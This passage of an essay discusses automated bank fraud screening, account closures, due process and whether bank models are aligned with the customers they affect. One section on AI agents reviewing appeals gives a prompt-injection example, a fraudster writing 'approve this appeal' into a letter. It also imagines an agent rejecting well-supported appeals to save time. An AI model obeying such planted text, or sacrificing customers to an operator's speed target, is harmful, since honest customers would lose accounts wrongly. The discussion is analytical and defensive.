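Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those résumés may have suited no employer, so 20% is not a rate of wrongful exclusion. In a further simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, a single shared model helped the applicants who were hired, because they had more offers to choose from. Loan applicants would gain less from a shared model, because a lender that wrongly refuses one person doesn't have to lend to someone else instead.

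These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and they used exam questions and résumés rather than credit files. The 2026 mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues is closer to lending. One of its four models showed almost no neighbourhood gap, so it might still have approved an applicant refused by the other three. For now, shared data probably matters more in lending than shared language models, since none of the banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used generative AI to score credit.

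Kim and colleagues also found that applying to 30 employers instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to be hired when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. If the upholsterer's lenders all rely on one model, her tenth application will probably fail for the same reason as her first, and it may also lower her credit score.

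## Due process, and whether private companies owe it

Due process means a fair procedure for deciding whether to take something important away from someone. The phrase comes from the US Constitution, which forbids the government to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without it. If a bank is thinking of closing the upholsterer's account over her cash deposits, a fair procedure would have five main parts:

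- notice, so that she knows what the bank intends to do and has time to respond
- reasons, meaning the facts and the rule that the bank is relying on
- a chance to answer, for example with receipts from the customers who paid her in cash
- an impartial decider, who has no stake in the result and has not already made up their mind
- a decision that rests only on evidence she had a chance to answer.

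All five come from a longer list by Henry Friendly, a US appeals court judge, who was writing about government agencies in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975). His list also includes the rights to call witnesses, cross-examine hostile ones and have a lawyer, according to Ballotpedia. *Fair Hearing in Historical Perspective* (1979) describes people struggling to get past "the endless, repetitive clatter of the computer" to a human response, and suggests that Friendly partly had this in mind.

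The fairness of a procedure is separate from its accuracy. A bank might close accounts correctly 99 times in 100 but never tell anyone why, leaving the hundredth customer with no way to correct the mistake. A careful hearing can reach the wrong answer because a witness lied. Due process also doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. A lender that set an unjustifiably high bar for sole traders could give each of them notice, reasons and a hearing, and still refuse them all.

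### How much process is enough

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The city had let them object in writing beforehand but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The Court reasoned that someone with no other income may be unable to buy food while she waits, let alone fight the decision. At the hearing, recipients had to be able to speak, present evidence and question witnesses before an impartial official.

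In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical condition, without a full hearing first, as long as he could have one afterwards. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, that the dispute rested mainly on doctors' reports, and that Eldridge would receive back pay if he won. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the family had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped.

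The Court weighed three factors, which American judges still use:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

These can be turned into a rough calculation. Let *e* be the chance of a wrong decision without the safeguard, *e′* the chance with it, *H* the harm that a wrong decision does to the person, and *K* the cost of the safeguard per case, including any losses to other people. The safeguard is worth having when

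(*e* − *e′*) × *H* > *K*.

The break-even rule for blocking payments included only the operator's costs. Here *H* is the customer's loss, which can be far larger. The figures below are invented.

| Decision | Safeguard | Mistakes avoided | Harm of each | Benefit per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | Text asking the customer to confirm | 70 in 100 | £10 | £7 | 10p |
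| Declined payment | Staff review | 80 in 100 | £10 | £8 | £40 |
| Frozen wage account | Staff review within a day | 30 in 100 | £1,000 | £300 | £40 |
| Frozen wage account | Hearing before the freeze | 40 in 100 | £1,000 | £400 | £1,500 |

The text message and the next-day review are worth having, but the other two safeguards are not. A hearing before the freeze is expensive because it alerts thieves, who can then empty their accounts. If half the accounts each hold £3,000 of stolen money, the expected loss is £1,500 per case. *Goldberg*'s requirement of a prior hearing doesn't suit fraud freezes, but its reasoning still applies. A person whose wages are in the frozen account can't wait weeks for a review, so the bank should freeze first and review very quickly.

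This calculation gives no value to a safeguard that never changes a result. If a bank's model made no mistakes, *e* would be zero, and by this calculation notice, reasons and hearings would be a waste of money. Yet a customer whose account was closed without notice or explanation could still complain that the bank had treated her as a risk to remove and not as a person it could talk to. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw raised a similar objection soon after *Mathews*, arguing that the Court had neglected people's dignity. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) quotes a more practical point from Mashaw's later work, that people trapped in a Kafkaesque procedure lose the ability to plan.

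Counting the insult as part of *H* would require someone to put a number on it. It seems better to guarantee everybody a minimum, such as notice, a reason and some way to reply, and to use the calculation only to decide what to add. For a declined payment, a single text message could provide all three. The reply has to reach somebody who can act on it, because a hearing that can't change anything is a poor way of showing respect.

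### What Citron asked of automated systems

Danielle Citron, a law professor, wrote about American government agencies whose software had begun to decide cases that officials used to decide. Colorado's benefits system made caseworkers say whether homeless people were "beggars", although no federal or state food stamp policy required the question. Programmers had in effect made a new rule while translating the old ones into code. Some systems ended people's benefits without notice. Others kept no record of how they had reached a decision, so the agency couldn't explain it properly. Hearings offered limited protection because of automation bias, the tendency to assume the computer is right.

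She proposed several changes:

- Systems should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules used at every step and of who entered the facts.
- Agencies should train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail any reliance on the computer's decision.
- Vendors should publish the source code, with exceptions for systems such as the no-fly list.
- Agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, for instance where people can plead extenuating circumstances.
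- Courts should apply the *Mathews* factors to all the cases a program will decide, not only to the one before them.

The last proposal greatly changes the arithmetic. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine a program and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that costs 1,000 people $2,000 each. The expected benefit to one claimant is $200, so a court looking only at her case would refuse to require the examination. For all 1,000 people, the expected benefit is $200,000. Citron argued that an extra hearing costs roughly the same every time, whereas a corrected program can decide later cases at almost no extra cost.

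One competent examination of Bank of America's fraud filter would have shown that it caught every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal, and could have done more good than thousands of separate appeals. Audit trails may be less useful for modern fraud models, which can combine hundreds of small decision trees. A record of every step would be accurate but would explain very little to a customer.

Citron seems to have been less worried about private fraud screening, writing that the logic used to predict credit card fraud would probably be discarded if it regularly erred. Whether a firm would discard it depends on which errors cost the firm money. A bank can do best financially with a threshold at which more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Citron described the same problem in the no-fly list, where officials might fix the program if it missed a terrorist but probably wouldn't if it flagged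 a four-year-old.

Citron later extended the idea to scoring systems in general. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argued that regulators should test these systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a mistaken score. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo argued that government agencies should adopt new tools only when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy. A bank doesn't govern anyone, so requiring banks to provide due process needs a different justification.

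### The argument for duties on private gatekeepers

The constitutional right to due process applies against the government, not against a private bank. But Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, observed that the ideal had spread to many institutions that the Constitution doesn't bind, based on the idea that people have a right "to know why and to respond". The argument for applying it to gatekeepers has four premises:

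1. People need the service to work and live.
2. Someone whom a gatekeeper excludes has few alternatives.
3. The state compels much of the screening.
4. A firm with this much power over people, which it exercises partly on the state's behalf, owes them a fair procedure.

The need is clearest for a basic bank account, which people use to receive wages and pay rent. It is nearly as clear for card processing if most of the upholsterer's customers pay by card. She could manage without a £3,000 loan, though her business would grow more slowly, and nobody needs an account at a private bank for the wealthy.

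Whether a person has alternatives depends on why the gatekeeper excluded her. Another bank may accept her if the first one misread her deposits, but trying elsewhere may not help if she is on a shared fraud list or the mistake is in her credit file.

The state's role is large but uneven. Laws against money laundering require banks to screen their customers, but seldom to close a particular account. Lenders, by contrast, have their own commercial reasons to predict who will default. The argument that companies owe due process because the state compels them to act is therefore strongest for money-laundering checks, where the law also does most to stop banks from explaining their decisions.

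The idea that a business's power over people gives it duties to them has a long history. The common law required innkeepers and carriers to serve travellers unless they had a good reason to refuse. The state's involvement strengthens the case for requiring due process from a company but doesn't seem essential to it. A firm that could cut a person off from her wages would owe her an explanation even if no law required it to screen anyone.

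### Four replies

American constitutional law does not generally extend due process duties to private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), Catherine Jackson sued a private electricity company for cutting off her supply over unpaid bills without, she said, adequate notice or a hearing. The state heavily regulated the company, which had at least a partial monopoly, but the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not apply because the state had not ordered the disconnection. A bank usually has more competitors than an electricity company, so its customers would have an even weaker claim unless the government had told the bank to exclude them.

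*Jackson* settles only what the Constitution requires. Legislatures can still impose procedural duties on private firms, and many American states require utilities to give notice before disconnecting a household.

Another reply appeals to freedom of contract. The upholsterer can leave her bank without giving a reason, so perhaps the bank should be free to leave her. *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) describes the ability to turn a customer away as a basic tool of risk management. But she has more to lose than the bank does, and a bank required to give reasons and hear her reply could still end the relationship afterwards. The appeal to contract is weakest when the bank freezes an account, because it is then keeping the customer from money she has already deposited.

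Without a legal duty, competition may still lead banks to treat customers fairly over declined payments, which are common enough for customers to notice and switch cards. It is less likely to do so for account closures. Few people expect their account to be closed, so few choose a bank for the way it handles closures. A bank known for generous appeals might also attract fraudsters, which gives every bank a reason to be no more generous than its rivals. A legal duty on all banks would remove that disadvantage.

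The most serious objection is that other customers will pay. British banks closed just over 343,000 accounts in 2022. If a staff review cost £40, a hypothetical figure, reviewing every closure would have cost about £14 million, or roughly 1% of what criminals stole through payment fraud in 2025. That seems affordable, but hearings at £400 each would have cost £137 million. If closing accounts became expensive, banks might also accept fewer doubtful customers, and people with little credit history would suffer most. Making banks explain refusals as well as closures would expose some of these rejections but wouldn't prevent them.

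The replies therefore support limiting the duty more than rejecting it. The case for a fast and serious review is strong when a bank freezes someone's wages or puts her on a shared list. A lender that refuses a loan may owe the applicant only a reason and a chance to correct the file.

### Two closures in New Zealand

Two decisions from New Zealand's banking ombudsman show what procedural duties a bank can have even when it remains free to close an account. Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close customer's accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction* (2026) concerns Bianca, who had opened three accounts but not yet used them when $1,756 arrived from an overseas construction company where a business colleague worked. The sender told the bank that the money had been paid under false pretences. The bank froze the accounts, investigated and then closed all three, although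 she said she had cooperated fully in returning the money.

The ombudsman accepted that Bianca was innocent but held that this "did not limit the bank's discretion". The terms allowed the bank to close an account if it had good reason, such as a suspicion that somebody was using it for fraud. The bank had given her notice and considered her response before making a final decision. It could have warned her instead but did not have to.

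Bianca received most elements of due process but still lost, because the bank could close her accounts whether or not she had taken part in the fraud. A chance to respond is worth much less when proving innocence isn't enough to keep an account. The closure probably did her little practical harm, since she hadn't started using the accounts, but it would be much harsher for someone whose wages were paid into one of them.

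The other customer, James, said that he did suffer, because his bank's actions disrupted his benefit payments and made it difficult to bank elsewhere. He had sold a custom-made identification card for $50, but the buyer wanted the money back and contacted James's bank. The bank suspected fraud, froze the account and eventually closed it. James said that the buyer had just changed his mind, and he promptly sent screenshots of their emails.

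The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026) sided with the bank, which told James of its suspicions in mid-January and closed his account in late February. The bank had explained that it could not obtain or verify the information it needed. The published decision makes no finding on whether the sale was fraudulent. The bank may have been more worried about the sale of identification cards than about the $50, and that concern could justify ending the relationship. But it doesn't explain why a man on benefits should lose the use of his account in the meantime. Under the *Mathews* factors, the bank would have had a strong reason to let his benefits through while it investigated.

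### The dispute over "debanking"

Public debate about account closures has focused mostly on politics. In June 2023 the British politician Nigel Farage said Coutts, a private bank, was closing his account. NatWest, which owns Coutts, offered him an ordinary account and said he no longer met Coutts's wealth requirement. Farage then used his data-protection rights to obtain a 40-page internal file, which showed that a reputational risk committee had also considered his views incompatible with the bank's values.

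NatWest's chief executive resigned after admitting that she had discussed Nigel Farage's accounts with a BBC journalist. The Financial Conduct Authority reported in September 2023 that banks had not been closing accounts over political views, a finding that Farage called farcical. Lawyers appointed by NatWest concluded that the closure of his accounts was lawful but that the bank had failed to treat him fairly. The bank apologised and settled with him in March 2025, and Britain has since tightened its rules on closing accounts.

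The Coutts affair shows how much difference access to the file can make. Without it, Farage could have disputed only the explanation about his wealth. People made the decision, so the case is little evidence about faulty models.

In August 2025, US President Trump issued the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025). It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the firm disfavours for political reasons. The order told regulators to stop using reputation risk in ways that could lead to such debanking, and to look for banks that had engaged in it. It also required lenders in the Small Business Administration's programmes to try to find and reinstate customers they had unlawfully excluded on these grounds.

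Two federal bank supervisors, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have since put part of the order into a rule, which took effect on 9 June (Federal Register, 2026). The rule bars them from criticising a bank over reputation risk or encouraging it to close accounts because of customers' political or religious views, but it does not restrict the banks themselves. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk*.

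In October 2026 the OCC reported on the nine largest banks it supervises. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists restrictions on sectors such as coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. The rejected customers came from both sides of politics. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC turned down a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners, and that Capital One refused both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group.

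The OCC could not determine how common such decisions were, and some cases did not establish that politics had caused the refusal. It accepted that money-laundering rules can justify turning a customer away but warned that banks could use them as a pretext. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives behind the OCC's report and considered reputation risk very real. The CFPB has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether it has the authority.

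Very little of this would help the upholsterer. If a model flags her cash deposits and the bank closes her account, the bank has not acted on her beliefs or on political objections to her trade. The order says banks must base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", and a closure based only on a crude score might fail that standard. But the order also says it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

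The order is harder to apply when a mosque loses its account because a model treats its donations as risky. The order covers banks that restrict access "directly or indirectly", which might include banks whose models use something closely tied to religion. But the restriction must still be "on the basis of" belief, and the CFPB now holds that the same phrase in credit law does not cover unintended effects.

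The reforms could even make banks rely more on automated scores. The OCC criticised the banks for lacking "clear and measurable standards", and a numerical threshold is an easy standard to adopt. It would leave less room for an employee's political prejudice, but it could still be wrong about a particular customer. The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints for its report. Many were presumably about ordinary mistakes, and counting those would help show how often banks wrongly exclude people, but the order doesn't require a count.

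## What alignment to the people affected requires

A fraud model can do everything its bank wants and still treat the bank's customers badly. A system is aligned with its operator when it pursues the goals its operator set, and with the people it affects when the operator could also justify to them its decisions and how it makes them. For a fraud model, those people include the customers it screens, anyone who loses money to a fraud it allows, and other customers, who pay for fraud and mistakes through higher fees.

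Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom*, similarly distinguish an AI system's direct goals from its social ones. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, give the example of a surveillance system that reliably helps an authoritarian government suppress dissidents. They hold that such a system is safe only if it is acceptable to the people it watches as well as to its operators.

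Serving the operator better is not enough to align an AI system with the people it affects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that follows someone's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, preferences, interests or values. A bank's model could progress from applying a threshold literally to serving the bank's considered interests without taking the customer's interests into account.

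### What the bank's threshold leaves out

Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank £500 and a false alarm costs it £20. By the usual break-even rule, the bank should block a payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 20 / (20 + 500), or about 4%. Now suppose a false alarm also costs the customer, an upholsterer, £400 because her fabric doesn't arrive and she loses several days' work. Counting her loss raises the threshold to (20 + 400) / (20 + 400 + 500), or about 46%.

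The two thresholds disagree about every payment with a risk between 4% and 46%. Take 1,000 payments that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent:

| | Block all 1,000 | Allow all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | £0 | £50,000 |
| Bank's false-alarm costs | £18,000 | £0 |
| Honest customers' losses | £360,000 | £0 |
| Total | £378,000 | £50,000 |

The bank saves £32,000 by blocking them all, while 900 honest customers lose £360,000. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because its 10% estimate is correct. The system is fully aligned with the bank, but the customers still have a strong complaint.

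The 46% threshold depends on the customer losing £400, which is far too high an estimate for most declined payments. If she only has to tap "yes, this was me", her loss might be £1, and the threshold stays at about 4%.

Instead of blocking fewer payments, the bank can reduce the customer's loss. Suppose it reviews every blocked payment the next day, at a cost of £40 per review, and this cuts an honest customer's loss from £400 to £40. The best threshold is then about 18%. The bank can block many payments it would have had to allow at 46%, because wrongly blocking a payment now does much less harm.

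Customers who agree to a bank's terms may not have meaningfully consented to its automated screening. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt this kind of consent. People rarely know enough about an automated system to give informed consent, and they often can't reasonably go without the service it controls. Even if the upholsterer read that her bank uses automated screening, she is unlikely to have read that, at the margin, it will block 25 honest payments to stop one £500 fraud.

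### Principles that the people affected could accept

Adding up losses is one way to include the customer, but people disagree about which losses count and how much. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle*, propose to settle such disagreements by a fair process. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems work in many settings that involve several parties.
2. Two popular standards, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance in these settings.
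3. Both standards also neglect the need to justify a system's operation to the people it influences, who hold different values.
4. Principles that come from a fair process can meet that need and can adapt to different contexts.
5. Developers should therefore align AI systems with such principles.

Fraud screening supports the second premise. Telling a system to be "harmless" doesn't settle whether it should block a payment, because blocking it may hurt the upholsterer and allowing it may hurt a fraud victim. Telling it to "follow human intentions" only leads back to the bank's 4% if those intentions are the bank's.

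The fourth premise is more doubtful, because a fair process for choosing principles doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them. Schuster and Kilov imagine that the public deliberates and votes on principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing. The trained system then recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. The voters couldn't have foreseen this and can't fully work out how the system got from their principles to its advice.

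Fraud screening partly avoids this problem because people set the threshold and a regulator could inspect it. The patterns the model has learned to associate with fraud are harder to control. Even if a panel agreed that irregular income should not count against anyone, the model might still penalise sole traders for the pattern of their deposits.

It is also unclear which firms owe this kind of justification. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI within a society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to the worst-off. That standard plausibly covers ordinary bank accounts. It would also change the threshold for blocking a payment. If £400 lost by someone without savings counts double, the bank should block her payment only when the chance of fraud exceeds 62%.

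### Considering the person

Staff can apply a fair rule to someone without giving her any thought. Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that this is part of what is wrong with some automated decisions:

1. Decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers believe about a person and how they act on it.
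2. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties.
3. Such a violation is a weighty reason against using an opaque system.

Suppose the upholsterer's bank closes her account because of a high risk score, and nobody there can tell whether the score reflects her cash deposits or a news story about someone else with her name. The staff can't check whether their suspicion is well founded or judge whether the facts behind it are a good reason to close the account.

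Considering an applicant is different from disclosing information to her. If the duty is to consider her, a bank that studies her file conscientiously but tells her nothing may come closer to meeting it than one that sends her a full model printout that no employee has thought about.

The second premise needs limits. A doctor can treat a patient considerately while relying on a blood test whose chemistry she doesn't understand, if she knows what the test detects and when it fails. Perhaps a bank likewise needs to know only what its model detects and when it fails. A bank with thousands of flags can't think hard about each one. When a customer can release a declined payment by text, it is probably enough for the bank to have considered the policy carefully in advance. Before the bank closes someone's account, a member of staff should consider that customer individually.

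### Explaining the rules

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts from the excluded person's need for informed self-advocacy. This is her term for being able to present one's interests to decision-makers, adapt one's behaviour to their rules, and get mistakes corrected.

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with hierarchical institutions that they can't reasonably avoid, including private ones.
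2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

One objection to the third premise is that evidence of a mistake is enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled jobs that used personality tests and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. They would not know what the test was supposed to measure, so they could not tell whether "red" was a good reason to reject them.

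The fourth premise faces a dilemma because a simple explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed one for each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a general account of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them apply it.

A general explanation of how a system works can help people correct its mistakes. An Australian government algorithm estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice. But a general explanation can also leave someone stuck. In Indiana, people whose welfare claims failed received notices citing "failure to cooperate". A caseworker could once have told them which document or signature was missing,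 but under the automated system they had nobody to call.

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the explanations people have reason to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and prefers to judge the systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified explanation of a complex model can create an illusion of understanding. She would prohibit opaque systems in some high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. For other benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations.

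Explanations also have value beyond the individual case. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure requirements give organisations a reason to understand and validate their own systems. A bank that must explain account closures may discover that its staff don't know why the model recommends them.

How much explanation people need also depends on the market. Vredenburgh suggests that personal explanations matter less if lenders have to use several credit-scoring models, and more if people need credit to get on in life. By the same reasoning, these explanations matter most when every lender uses the same score.

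### An accurate bank and a patient one

Imagine two banks that each close 10,000 accounts a year. The accurate bank makes only one mistaken closure, but it never gives reasons and throws complaints away unread. The patient bank explains every proposed closure and gives every affected customer a hearing, yet 2,000 of the closures it makes after those hearings are mistakes.

Most people would probably rather be customers of the accurate bank, and so would anyone who judges only by outcomes. Being heard does little to make up for losing an account they should have kept. If the patient bank's hearings leave 2,000 mistakes uncorrected, its staff may be listening politely but giving the evidence too little weight, which would hardly count as consideration. The hearings also fail to give customers a reliable way to correct mistakes, which is part of what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy.

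The accurate bank's opacity is also a problem. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque algorithm can undermine its users' autonomy even if it is reliable, because it hides how they could affect the result. The upholsterer might keep her account safe by depositing her takings every week or sending the bank her invoices, but she can only guess what would help. The same is true for every other customer who worries about losing an account, including the great majority who never will.

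A more practical problem is that the thought experiment stipulates that the accurate bank makes only one mistake, without explaining how anyone could know this. A real bank never sees what the customers it dropped would have done next, and this one has thrown away the letters from which it might have learned. Taylor's approach therefore needs something like an appeals process to supply the outcomes needed to judge the system.

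The accurate bank is clearly better for declined card payments. For account closures, nobody has to choose between the two banks, because the accurate one could give reasons and read the replies without becoming less accurate. If it is as accurate as it believes, it will have few decisions to reverse.

### Leniency has victims too

So far the argument has favored the upholsterer, partly because it has left out the fraud victim. If the bank raises its threshold for the upholsterer's sake, it will also let through payments that steal from other people. Those people didn't choose the system either, and they have as good a claim to a justification as she does.

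A fairer calculation includes them. Let *C* be the bank's cost for a false alarm and *H* the blocked customer's loss. Let *L* be the bank's loss from a missed fraud and *V* whatever the victim loses beyond that. Blocking then does less harm overall when

*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*C* + *H* + *L* + *V*).

If *C* is £20 and *H* is £400, a fraud that costs the bank £500 and the victim nothing gives the 46% threshold. If a scam instead takes £10,000 from a victim nobody will reimburse, the threshold falls back to 4%. Counting everyone's losses can therefore favour strict screening.

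The size of the honest customer's loss matters just as much. In the earlier example of a bank screening a million payments, raising the threshold from 700 to 800 spares 7,992 honest payments and lets through 200 more frauds. If each false alarm costs the bank £20 and the customer £400, the higher threshold does less harm unless the average fraud costs more than about £16,800. If the customer loses only £10, the break-even average is about £1,200. Few banks seem likely to know which customer loss is closer to the truth, because they have little reason to measure it.

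Adding up losses can also let many small inconveniences outweigh one person's ruin. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A bank can't partly block a payment, but holding only the disputed part of a balance, as some Indian courts require, respects both the possible victim's claim and the account holder's.

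The talk also recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. That could suit borderline loan applications, but it works badly for fraud checks, since a thief could keep trying until a payment went through.

The two errors may also differ morally. When a bank freezes an innocent person's account, the bank does the harm, whereas a missed fraud is mainly the thief's doing. This gives the bank some reason to be more careful about freezes than the totals alone would justify. It isn't a very strong reason, because customers also pay their bank to keep their money safe.

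The bank should not do all this weighing alone, since it has money at stake. Parliament or a regulator could set the value of *H*, much as transport ministries put a price on an hour's delay when they plan roads. Fraud victims and people who have lost accounts by mistake could give evidence about the figure. Schuster and Kilov favour such indirect democratic oversight because direct public participation in every system would be slow and burden the participants. They would combine it with reasonable justifications for decisions, which people could contest. A regulator's figure would make the policy more legitimate, but the upholsterer would still need a way to show that the bank was wrong about her.

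### Agents that review customers and appeals

A fraud model produces a score, while a language-model agent can read a customer's letter, look for evidence and recommend a decision. It could notice that her receipts explain her deposits, which would be an improvement. But the agent also takes instructions from the bank. If the bank tells it to clear appeals quickly, an obedient agent might reject good ones because they take longer to check.

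AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should treat different people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should act on instructions from Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else only as information, but it should still care about those people and not harm or deceive them on behalf of an operator or user. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and gives none of that authority to text in a document the model reads.

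A customer's protection therefore depends partly on how she reaches the agent. If the upholsterer appeals through a chatbot built on Claude, she is a user. The constitution says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere. If a back-office agent reads the same appeal in her file, she is a third party and has only the more general protections.

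The agent is right not to follow instructions in the letter, because otherwise a fraudster could unlock an account by writing "approve this appeal". It should still treat the attached receipts as evidence. A general rule against harming third parties doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be, because the upholsterer and a possible fraud victim are both third parties. Gabriel and Keeling find "harmless" incomplete in this way.

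Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons for many of its rules. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, an online essay, expects these reasons to help a capable model extend the rules to new situations. Who should write the rules is a separate question. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged the "outsized role" that developers play in choosing a model's values. It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and they cast 38,252 votes. According to Schuster and Kilov, the participants agreed on most statements but split into two groups over others, including whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised people. That disagreement bears directly on whether a loss should count for more when the customer has no savings.

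The mortgage audits by Agarwal and colleagues test how language models treat third parties, because the applicant appears only as a file. But the audits compare groups of applicants, so they would not detect a model that wrongly dismissed appeals from every group equally. A more direct test would give an agent a set of appeals, some with good evidence, and vary only the bank's instructions. If the agent upheld fewer of the well-supported appeals when told to save time, it would be putting the bank's interests ahead of the customers'.

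### American guidance on bank models

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and another supervisor, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (see also OCC, 2026), but applies to conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI. It would therefore cover a typical fraud model but not an agent that investigates the model's alerts. The supervisors still expect banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need.

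The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a filter like Bank of America's might fall outside it today. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Extending the guidance to agents would help customers only indirectly, because the guidance is mostly about risks to banks. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A customer's loss can meet that definition if it leads to a fine or a lawsuit, but a loss she doesn't contest probably doesn't. The guidance recommends "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It also invites questions from business managers affected by a model's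 results, but gives customers no comparable role.

The supervisors plan to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG. They had not yet done so by 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). They could use the request to ask banks how often their AI agents recommend freezing or closing an honest customer's account, and how each mistake affects the customer.

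## Notice, reasons and the case for secrecy

American and European law both give people who are refused a loan some right to know why. Someone whose bank closes her account over suspected fraud often has no such right, although she may have more to lose. Part of this difference is easy to defend, because an explanation could show fraudsters how to avoid detection, but the exemptions for fraud checks are much broader than that purpose requires.

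### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

An adverse action notice is the notice of reasons that American law requires when a lender refuses credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied the report.

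A notice that gives a specific reason can expose a mistake at once. If the upholsterer's file contains another woman's unpaid phone contract, she will see from the reason "delinquent phone account" that something is wrong, because she never had that contract. She couldn't detect the error from "insufficient credit score."

Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons. A lender typically runs a second calculation to estimate which inputs lowered the score most, then matches the results to phrases on a standard form, and either step can go wrong. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, one language model cited applicants' credit history although its prompt contained none. A notice that repeated this reason would have been false.

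The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with the duty to give reasons when a complex algorithm makes the decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from the agency's sample checklist if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with guidance on matching people to records by name alone. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the ECOA and its regulation. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's advice to lenders, suggests checking policies against the law itself and warns that state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. A lender that ticks a reason that doesn't fit is therefore probably still breaking the law,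 though the Bureau is probably less likely to object.

The ECOA covers only credit. Banks must name any screening agency whose report led them to refuse an account, but no general federal rule makes them explain why their own fraud model led them to close one.

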